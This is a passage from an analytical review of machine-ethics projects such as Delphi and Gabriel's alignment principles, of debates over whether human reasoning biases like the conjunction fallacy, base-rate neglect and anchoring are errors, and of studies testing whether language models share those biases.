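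*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes a more ambitious attempt, Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Small changes in wording could change its answer. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations it hadn't seen, Delphi was 92.8% accurate, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, where accuracy means agreement with the people who supplied or checked the judgements. The public sent the online version more than four million questions, which drew biased answers as well as good ones.

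Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) responded to the first version of the Delphi paper in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They point out that much of the training material came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and that the annotators with known backgrounds were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States. Some of Delphi's answers weren't moral judgements. One answer, that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was bad, is health advice.

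Their main objection is that Delphi was normative, although Jiang and colleagues called it descriptive. Answering "you shouldn't" amounts to telling someone what to do. The objection is right about Delphi's answers, but changing their format would partly address it. "About 70% of the Americans we asked would disapprove" is a description, and the user can decide what to conclude from it.

Such an answer would also preserve disagreement, which Delphi's single verdicts hid. Three crowdworkers rated each of its open-ended answers, and the majority decided. If 60% of such workers find an answer acceptable, a majority of three will accept it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. The answer then usually counts as correct, and the verdict doesn't show that 40% reject it. Talat and colleagues argue that an average of opinions can't replace the debate through which people change their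 moral views.

In a revised version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They present Delphi as a first step towards the half of Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium that starts from common judgements. But Delphi's training gave it no way to identify which of those judgements to reject.

### Different norms for machines

Both projects assume that a machine should do what people think is right, but people may not want the same conduct from a machine as from each other. Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015). In two online experiments, 316 participants judged a repairman or a repair robot that could save several people by redirecting a runaway train towards one person. They expected the robot more strongly than the man to sacrifice the one person, and blamed it more if it did nothing. They blamed the man more for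 acting than for doing nothing.

Simon Myers and Jim Everett ran four studies of moral advice with 2,604 participants, published in 2025 as *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Participants expected an AI to make utilitarian decisions, but they trusted both human and AI advisers less when the advice was utilitarian. They also trusted AI advisers less than human ones in general. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human adviser.

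A developer who wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to decide which opinion to follow. People might expect a machine to sacrifice one person to save several, yet not trust it after it recommends doing so. These findings are also a problem for training on Reddit, where people mostly judge other people. A machine could learn those judgements perfectly and still break the norms that the same people apply to machines.

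Kim and colleagues give such expectations a limited role. In some places drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and this is safe because everyone expects it. Elsewhere the same move causes accidents. If drivers expect a self-driving car to wait, that is a good reason for it to wait, because people could get hurt if it didn't. But if people expected cars to stop only for well-dressed pedestrians, that would not be a reason to build cars that way.

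### Fair principles for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, also denies that a machine can become ethical just by learning from people's choices, since people can be mistaken. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ. He doesn't think developers should look for the true moral theory and program it in. Even someone who discovered it could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably reject it.

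He considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for principles that people with different outlooks already agree on, for whatever reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the leading candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid acts such as violence, and don't specify which goals a machine should pursue. Rights to health care or education would provide more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

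Published codes of AI ethics seem to show wider agreement. A review of 84 documents found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Gabriel is cautious about this agreement because the terms meant different things in different documents, companies had written more of the documents than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

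Gabriel's second way is Rawls's veil of ignorance. People imagine choosing principles for AI without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs, so nobody can favour themselves. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe. He suggests more tentatively that they would also want people to keep some control over it and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. His third way is to combine people's actual views, by voting or discussion, which raises the same question about voting rules as the Moral Machine did.

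Gabriel's proposal also needs a moral premise, that people are free and equal. Someone who believes that a religious authority should decide these questions has no reason to accept a procedure that gives every view the same standing. Gabriel could reply that some premise is unavoidable and that this one leaves people freer to live by their own beliefs than the alternatives do. That is a good reason to prefer it, but mainly for people who already value that freedom. Agreement reached in advance also may not last. Gabriel asks that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice, so developers would have to ask them again.

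## Whether human biases are errors

A machine that learns from people will pick up their biases along with their values. Copying those biases does little harm if they are sound reasoning that psychologists have misread, but if they are errors, a developer needs a good reason to copy them, such as a task that requires imitating people. Three of the best-studied biases are the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect and anchoring. Researchers have offered four main defenses of the people who show them.

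One defence of human reasoning is that people know the right rule but misapply it when they lose concentration or forget a number, much as Cohen argued. If so, a machine should follow the rule rather than copy people's answers.

Another possible explanation for apparent biases is that participants answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant to ask. If a stranger asks "Do you know what time it is?", most people reply with the time, not with "yes". A machine should learn to read questions this way too, but it should still answer the literal question correctly when that is what matters.

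Critics can also argue that the experimenter judged the answers by the wrong standard, as Oaksford and Chater argued about the four-card task. If the critics are right, a machine can safely copy people's answers.

The remaining defence of human biases is that people do the best they can with limited time and memory. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked some students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked others about seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place. Words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, and nobody had time to count. Estimating from memory is a reasonable method even though it fails here, but a machine that can search the novel doesn't need it.

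### The Linda problem

The same article contains the most famous example of the conjunction fallacy. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The feminist bank teller was ranked higher by 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics and by 85% of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school.

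Students who ranked Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller are accused of breaking the rule that P(A and B) ≤ P(A), by which a day is no more likely to be wet and windy than to be wet. Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged how well Linda fits each description and gave that as the probability. They call this the representativeness heuristic. When other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, their average ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the average ranks for probability.

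Perhaps participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman reworded the statement to make clear that Linda might or might not be a feminist. The share who rated the feminist bank teller as more probable fell from 82% to 57%. The misreading may therefore explain some of the answers, but probably not most of them. The effect also appeared when separate groups each ranked only one of the two statements, and so had no reason to contrast them.

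A subtler suggestion is that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", or "well supported by what you told me". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman of Linda's age has a 2% chance of being a bank teller and a 0.2% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Linda's description changes these chances to 1% and 0.8%. "Bank teller" is still more probable, but the description has halved its probability and quadrupled that of "feminist bank teller". Anyone who took the question to be about support would be right to choose "feminist bank teller".

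Katya Tentori and her collaborators have reported experiments suggesting that support of this kind drives the fallacy more than probability does. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) objects that the well-supported details in those experiments were also the ones most relevant to the conversation, so either support or relevance could explain the results. Either explanation would make the answers more sensible than they look.

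Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would rather bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, although with the figures above that bet is worth 8 cents and the other is worth 10. The money was imaginary, but in another experiment 125 students could win a real $25 if the sequence of colours they picked turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of these students, 65% picked green-red-green-red-red-red. They could have picked the same sequence without the first green, which was more likely to win because it appears whenever the longer one does and can also appear without it.

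Asking for counts reduced errors more than asking for bets did. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of students gave a higher one. When the survey covered 100 men and the questions asked "how many", only 25% did. When students also had to say first how many of the men were over 55, the share fell to 11%. None of these versions uses the word "probable", so that word can't explain the 65%. But people who get one version of a problem wrong and another right must be able to understand the rule.

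The psychologist Ralph Hertwig has argued that the conjunction effect disappears when the problem is stated in counts, and that ambiguous wording causes most of it. In 2001 he and Kahneman ran experiments to settle the matter, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. One ambiguity was in the word "and", since "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as in "friends and relatives". Wong, Cheng and Feldman repeated the study with 1,032 people. For Linda, they found the conjunction effect again and no support for the idea that ambiguity causes it. For a second character, James, they found no effect, so the fallacy seems to depend a good deal on the story.

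The idea that people merely slip has a modern version. Costello and Watts (2016) propose that people estimate probabilities correctly, except for random noise. In their model, a person counts remembered cases and misreads each one with a small probability d. An event with true probability P then gets an average estimate of

(1 − 2d) × P + d

Noise therefore raises estimates of rare events. If combinations are harder to remember, d is larger for them and their estimates rise further. Suppose "bank teller" has a probability of 5% and a d of 0.1, while "feminist bank teller" has a probability of 4% and a d of 0.15. The average estimates are 14% and about 18%, so the less probable description gets the higher estimate.

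This could explain why people's first estimates go wrong, but not how they judge arguments about the rule. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments. One was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller because she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65% of the students more. Choosing between the arguments didn't involve memory of past cases, and comparing two sentences takes so little time that limited resources are a poor explanation too.

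### Base rates and counts of people

The medical test is one example of base-rate neglect, and Samuels and colleagues describe an older one. In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants short descriptions of people, supposedly drawn at random from a set of 100. One group read that the set contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that it contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One description, of a man called Dick, contained nothing useful about his job, so the first group should have put the chance that he was an engineer at 30% and the second at 70%. The median answer in both groups was 50%. Participants given no description answered 30% and 70%, which shows that they knew how to use the base rate but ignored it when given a few useless facts.

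Participants may not have believed that the descriptions were a random sample, in which case the stated base rate was the wrong one to use. Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested this in 1988 by letting participants draw the descriptions themselves, and the participants gave the base rate more weight. Distrust of the sampling therefore explains part of the result, but it can't explain much of the error on problems that ask about a patient from routine screening.

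Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) offer a different defence in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. They argue that for most of history people learned about the world by meeting one case after another, and that percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. An experiment that uses percentages is therefore a poor test of whether people can reason about evidence, just as entering Roman numerals would be a poor test of whether a pocket calculator can multiply.

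Their main example is breast cancer screening. In percentages, 1% of women have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. Working out the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer takes several multiplications. In counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. The answer is 8 / (8 + 95), or 7.8%. A doctor who had seen these cases could forget the base rate without error, because 8 and 95 already reflect it.

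Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems like this to 60 students in Salzburg. They marked an answer as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students got 16% of the problems right when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as counts. In a shorter version, which gave only how many people tested positive and how many both tested positive and had the disease, they got 28% right with percentages and 50% with counts.

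Later studies confirm the improvement, though it is usually smaller. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs in which 4% of people solved such problems with percentages and 24% with counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of those who still failed had turned the counts back into percentages. Doctors can do much better, as in one comparison reported in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015), where 16 of 24 doctors were right with counts and 1 of 24 with percentages.

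In a study of 342 students, Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers. If counts worked by matching an ability that everyone has inherited, they should help nearly everyone. A simpler explanation is that counts make it easy to see which group is part of which, and leave less arithmetic to do. This explanation also fits the heart attack survey, where asking about men over 55 reduced errors even when the questions used percentages.

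The defence that people reason better with counts than with percentages explains the error without making the answer right. A doctor who misreads percentages and tells a patient that her chance of cancer is 80% has misinformed her, even if the doctor would have answered correctly with counts. Medical tests and journals often use percentages, so the difficulty also arises outside the laboratory. A machine can convert percentages into counts almost instantly, so there is no reason for it to copy the mistake.

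### Anchoring

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. Samuels and colleagues report that the median estimate was 45% for people who saw the number 65 and 25% for people who saw 10. The number was an anchor, a value that people consider before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. This effect is easy to call an error because a random number gives no information about the true percentage.

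Anchoring has held up well in large replications. The Many Labs project tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and *Investigating Variation in Replicability* lists anchoring among the 10 that replicated consistently. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026) combines 2,601 results and finds that estimates made after high and low anchors differ by an average of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person given a high anchor makes a higher estimate than about 80% of people given a low one. The effect stays large after a correction for unpublished failures.

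Most of those experiments, however, didn't use a wheel. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number. Many researchers instead make the anchor look informative, for example by presenting it as another participant's answer. Suppose someone would have guessed that a river is 3,000 km long and then hears that another person said 6,000. If the other person is equally likely to be right, a sensible compromise is 4,500. If the other person had said 1,500, the same reasoning would give 2,250. The anchor changes the estimate by 2,250 km without any error in reasoning. The claim that participants are answering a different question, or using information the experimenter thinks they should ignore, is therefore stronger for anchoring than for Linda.

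It doesn't work for the wheel, where anyone could see that the number was random. Here the usual defence is that people start from the anchor, adjust in steps and stop when another step isn't worth the effort. Suppose someone would settle on 25% if they thought for long enough, and each step halves the remaining distance. If they start from 65, the first step removes 20 points of error, the next 10 and the next 5. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes more than 6 points of error, they should stop after two steps, at 35%. If they start from 10, they should stop after one step, at 17.5%. The two answers are 17.5 points apart, even though stopping there was the best choice in each case.

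Falk Lieder and colleagues developed an account of this kind in 2018 and found that people relied more on anchors when time was more valuable. If they are right, putting people under time pressure should generally increase anchoring. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, with four preregistered studies and a total of 898 people, and found no such increase in any study. The overall correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09.

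Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In two of the studies, the researchers changed how people answered, for instance by using a visual scale, and anchoring largely disappeared, so there was little anchoring for time pressure to increase. In a study where people estimated river lengths, those with a time limit worked faster but didn't report feeling more hurried. The best test used general-knowledge questions, such as the top speed of a house cat. A seven-second limit reduced the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2 but didn't strengthen anchoring. Röseler and colleagues conclude that the simple version of the model, in which people move steadily away from the anchor, is wrong. They suggest that people may move back and forth instead.

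Results on mental effort conflict too. If people stop early to save effort, distraction and payment should both affect anchoring. In three replications with 657 people, Röseler (2024) found that anchoring was just as strong whether or not people had to keep something else in mind. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, includes a new experiment with 1,968 people in which such a distraction affected anchoring but payment did not.

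Even if the account were correct, it would only justify stopping early, not starting from the wheel's number when a person could begin with a rough guess of their own. A machine for which each step was only as bad as 1 point of error should take five steps from 65 and finish at about 26%.

### What Gigerenzer and his opponents disagreed about

In a 1996 debate with Kahneman and Tversky in *Psychological Review*, Gigerenzer argued that their standard was too narrow. Some statisticians apply probability only to repeatable events. On their view, the claim that one woman is a bank teller has no probability, so a ranking of statements about Linda can't break the laws of probability. Gigerenzer also argued that "representativeness" was too vague to predict when people would go wrong, and that errors often shrank or disappeared when problems used counts.

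Kahneman and Tversky replied that people talk sensibly about the chances of single events all the time. They had themselves reported the effect of counts in 1983, as Navarrete and Mandel acknowledge in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2016). Counts don't always help. When Kahneman and Tversky asked one group how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and another group how many were feminist bank tellers, the second group gave higher numbers.

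Kahneman and Tversky's argument about Linda is stronger than Gigerenzer's. A die can be rolled repeatedly, so the bet is not limited to a single event, and most students still chose the worse bet. A doctor also has to advise one patient at a time, and that patient wants to know her own chances. Gigerenzer could answer that the doctor should tell her how many women out of 100 with the same test result have cancer. That is a good way to explain a risk, but the patient still has to decide what the number means for her.

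In *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002), Samuels, Stich and Michael Bishop argued that the two sides disagreed much less than they said. They separated each side's main claims from its slogans, such as Kahneman and Tversky's line, once written, that man "is not Bayesian at all" and Gigerenzer's about making cognitive illusions "disappear". One side's main claim is that people make systematic errors on many problems, and the other's is that people do well on many problems when the information comes in a suitable form. Both can be true, and the heart attack survey supports both. Samuels, Stich and Bishop accepted that some disputes were real, including the one about single events.

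Samuels and Stich later defended a "middle way". They reject the bleakest view, that untrained people have only faulty rules of thumb to reason with, but they also think some evolutionary psychologists are too optimistic about human reasoning. This seems right, but it makes the question harder for developers, who can't design a system to treat human judgement as reliable or unreliable in general, because the same person's reliability may depend on how a problem is worded.

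### Which answers able reasoners give

In 1998, Keith Stanovich and Richard West published a study of who makes these errors. Of the 150 students who answered the Linda problem, about four in five committed the fallacy. Those who did had scored on average 82 points lower than the rest on the SAT, an American university entrance test. But on some base-rate problems, students who gave the Bayesian answer had scored no higher on the SAT than those who ignored the base rate.

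Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the test score or schizotypy score of the person who gives it. But test scores can help in choosing between explanations for the answer. If people rank the feminist bank teller higher because they are good at working out what a speaker means, able students should do so at least as often as others. They did so less often, which counts against that explanation, though not decisively, because able students may have met more trick questions or taken more statistics. Tversky and Kahneman found that only 36% of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses made the error when they rated the two statements side by side.

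The finding that more able students show less bias does not help separate errors from slips, since these students probably also lose concentration less often. It also depends on letting people compare versions of a problem. In experiments that Stanovich and West published in 2008, ability made little difference to several biases, including anchoring and the conjunction effect, because each student saw only one version and so had nothing to alert them to the relevant rule.

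Even this result is hard to interpret for anchoring. Using more than 50,000 estimates, Röseler, Weber and colleagues found in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* that researchers can't reliably measure how prone a particular person is to anchoring. Such an unreliable measure would show little connection with ability even if susceptibility to anchoring and ability were related.

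### What is left of the charges

Of these three biases, anchoring is the easiest to defend. Much of it may be a sensible response to numbers that look like hints. It is clearly an error when people know the numbers are random, but the effect seems to be weaker then. Base-rate neglect is a real error when people reason from percentages, although presenting the information better prevents some of it. The conjunction fallacy is the hardest to defend, because most people still made it when they were choosing between bets. It is less common than the original figure of 89%, and a small prompt can make it rare.

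Expertise in a subject does little to stop people from judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising physicians cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked them to rank her possible symptoms by probability. Partial paralysis is unusual in such patients and shortness of breath is typical. On average across the cases, 91% of the physicians ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above the unusual symptom listed by itself. Nearly all of them had understood the question, since 60 of the 62 who were asked said they had not taken a symptom listed by itself to mean that the patient had no others.

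A medical AI trained on those rankings would learn the error. Tversky and Kahneman discussed the answers with another 24 physicians who had made the same mistake. Most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. As with the medical test, their views on reflection would make better training material than their first answers.

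## Whether language models share human biases

Language models learn from text that contains both common reasoning errors and explanations of those errors, and later training changes how the models respond. Researchers therefore have to test how far models share human biases.

Whether language models share human biases matters to a doctor who asks one for a second opinion. If the model tends to make the same mistakes as the doctor, its agreement is little evidence that the doctor is right. A model that makes different mistakes may catch the doctor's, but developers won't be able to identify its flaws from psychologists' lists of human biases.

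### The early results

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a set of problems from the psychology literature, and it made several of the usual human errors. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), one of them was the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. Also in 2023, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested GPT models on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hagendorff and his colleagues reported that some human-like errors had appeared as the models grew larger and then mostly disappeared in ChatGPT.

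A model can get a famous problem right by reproducing the published answer, so success on it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), cited in Chandramouli and Gernand's *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), found that models' errors on such tasks were highly inconsistent and mostly unlike people's.

### How a paired test works

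In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) avoided famous problems by generating 30,000 new tests of 30 biases, which they ran on 20 models. Each test asks the model to make a decision twice, in separate conversations. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager who must choose what share of a budget to spend promoting a service on social media, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The second version differs only in asking beforehand whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

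If a₁ is the answer to the first version and a₂ the answer to the second, the usual form of the score is

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a move in the direction people move. Suppose people tend to give a higher answer to the second version of some test. Then k is −1, and a model that goes from 40% to 60% scores −1 × (40 − 60) / 60, or 0.33. A model that gives the same answer twice scores 0.

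Across the 20 models, the average score was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, and most of the other biases were also in the same direction as in humans. One exception was status quo bias, as the models tended to prefer change.

The sign of the score matters because random answers also differ between versions. A program that chose at random averaged about 0 because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. When Malberg and colleagues ignored the signs, the same program averaged 0.54, while the language models averaged between 0.32 and 0.41. A large unsigned score can therefore come from erratic answers rather than bias.

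In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) used the same tests but placed a user message before the decision. Even a neutral message raised the average unsigned score in seven of eight models, for example from 0.350 to 0.436 in a small Llama model. Because the score is unsigned, the increase could mean that the models became more biased or just less consistent. Either way, a test with one isolated question is a poor guide to what a model will do during a conversation.

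The test for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, asks the model to choose between a sure gain of a and a coin toss that either wins λ × a or loses a. The two versions differ only in which option comes first, and a model gets a high score by choosing the sure gain both times. A high score therefore shows a steady preference, rather than a response to something irrelevant as in the anchoring test. That preference may not be loss aversion. Malberg and colleagues set λ above 2 and describe the coin toss as the more profitable option on average, but that is true only if λ is above 3. At 2.5, the toss is worth 0.5 × 2.5a − 0.5 × a = 0.75a, so anyone who cared only about average winnings would take the sure gain.

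### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If this works like human deliberation, more reasoning should reduce bias.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this prediction with 30 of Malberg's scenarios, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already put in), the availability heuristic (judging by how easily examples come to mind) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). The seven models came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In each family, Kraishan compared a reasoning model with either a similar model that answered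 directly or the same model with its reasoning switched off. The reasoning models had limits of up to 8,192 tokens. Kraishan collected ten answers to every version of every scenario, using 12,350 calls in total.

The score was k times the change in the average answer, divided by the length of the scale:

| Bias | Average score | Kraishan's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction |
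| Availability | −0.035 | Absent |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Leans the opposite way |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | Leans the opposite way |
| Framing | −0.336 | Reliably reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Leans the opposite way |

The anchoring score amounts to a shift of about 16 points on a scale from 0% to 100%. All seven models showed anchoring. Four of the other five biases had negative averages in every model, but with just five scenarios per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing.

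Reasoning models were no less biased than the models Kraishan compared them with. Their scores were 0.031 further from zero, a difference that could be due to chance. The bias did not reliably shrink in any model as it reasoned for longer. Asking a model to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.057).

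The limits on reasoning did not work as intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 used more tokens when it was allowed more, but its average never went above 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason at much greater length, as the best ones now do. All seven models tested are also much less capable than the best current models.

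A more basic problem with the reversals is the order of subtraction. Malberg and colleagues subtract the second answer from the first, while Kraishan subtracts the first from the second, and both multiply the result by the same k. For the model that went from 40% to 60%, as people would, Malberg's formula gives +0.33 but Kraishan's gives −0.2. Unless Kraishan's code corrects for this, a human-like framing effect would look like a reversal. Anchoring could still have come out positive, because the full version of Malberg's formula can measure each answer's distance from a reference number, such as the anchor, which changes the k needed. Kraishan acknowledges that the results depart from Malberg's and suggests several reasons, including newer models, but doesn't discuss the order of subtraction.

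The loss aversion score is doubtful for another reason. The options swap places between the two versions, so a model that strongly prefers the coin toss in both moves from one end of the scale to the other and gets the most extreme score possible, even though its preference is perfectly consistent. Kraishan interprets a score far from zero as sensitivity to an irrelevant feature, which is wrong for this test.

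Chandramouli and Gernand found that six language models showed the usual human framing effect. The models chose between options for something at risk, such as 600 people or a $600,000 fund, where the safe option was certain to save a third. All six chose the safe option less often when the outcomes were worded as losses rather than gains, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from 84% to 5%. These models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand also describe a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

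So it is too early to say that the framing effect is reversed in language models, or that reasoning doesn't reduce it. Kraishan's finding that reasoning didn't shrink the biases is more reliable than the reported reversals, because the size of a score doesn't depend on its sign. On anchoring, other studies disagree. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites two that found less of it in reasoning models, and one in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the anchor.

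### Whether better models become more human

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, suggest that whether models share human biases depends on whether a question concerns beliefs or preferences. They asked 12 models 16 questions, 100 times each. One question about preferences has two parts. In the first, someone who has received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000. In the second, someone who has received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss that could lose $1,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and the coin toss in the second, even though in both parts the sure option leaves the person with $1,500 and the coin toss leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000.

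As models improved, their answers to the six questions about preferences became more human. Claude 2 mostly gave the human answer to one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten questions about beliefs, which covered topics including base rates and the gambler's fallacy, the models' answers became more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly gave the rational answer to two, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

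Bini and colleagues conjecture that better models form more accurate beliefs because they have more data and computing power, and have more human preferences because people rated their answers during training. They haven't tested this, but it is plausible, because a model can learn the correct answer to a question about a base rate, whereas for many choices it may have only the raters' approval to learn from. If the conjecture is right, developers who want models to choose consistently can't expect general improvement to bring this about. The models they studied date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models.

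Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied errors in logic in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. In one of their examples, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. We also know that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because Sally could have a king even if only the second possibility is true. According to the theory the paper uses, people notice that Sally's king matches the first possibility and dismiss the second too soon.

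Researchers generated 383 problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts a particular wrong answer, and gave them to 38 models. The models were right 40.6% of the time on average, and those that users rated more highly did no better. But when more highly rated models were wrong, a larger share of their answers tended to match the predicted fallacy (a rank correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises, which doesn't change what logically follows from them, prevented many of the fallacies, as it does in people.

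A correlation of 0.36 is modest, and Richardson and colleagues found no clear rise in the number of fallacies, only in their share of the errors. Since they chose every problem to tempt people into a fallacy, the models' low accuracy is weak evidence about their logical ability in general. The strongest models they tested included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later systems can produce long proofs that pass a computer's check, so the finding that better models are no more accurate may well be out of date. It is not yet known whether the later systems' remaining errors look more human.

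### Condemning others for the same answer

A model may also reason well and still, like people, judge others harshly for reasoning the same way. In 2019 Jack Cao and others published experiments about a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule requires. But when told of someone else who had judged the man more likely to be the doctor, they rated that person as unintelligent and immoral.

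Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 5,000 trials. Both models came close to following Bayes' rule, but both condemned people who had used it, even more than human participants did.

Whether this is hypocrisy depends on what the condemned person said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man starts with a 70% chance of being the doctor, and that 60% of doctors and 2% of nurses perform surgery. The chance that whoever operated is the doctor is then 98.6% if it was the man and 92.8% if it was the woman, so a small difference between the sexes is correct. But the models nearly always estimate that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes whoever operated certain to be the doctor. By that estimate, someone who still thought a male surgeon more likely than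 a female one to be a doctor would be mistaken, and the models could criticize them without inconsistency. That would not justify condemning someone who used only the base rates, before learning who had operated.

### Which biases to correct

Thorstad recommends "cautious optimism" about charges that language models are biased, along with a willingness to admit that some of the charges are true. The optimism comes from three cases in which the charge may be mistaken. In the first, models' knowledge of a subject affects their conditional reasoning. In the second, models seem to rely on the most easily retrieved information when they extract drug interactions from text. In the third, they show anchoring when they write code. This anchoring might be defensible, since a programmer who supplies half-finished code usually wants the model to build on it.

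Malberg's marketing manager could use a similar defence, because the question about 87% may look like a hint, as many anchors do in experiments on people. Researchers can test this by presenting the same number once as randomly generated and once as coming from a reliable source, as *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* does. If a model shifts its estimate just as far for the random number, it isn't treating the number as a hint.

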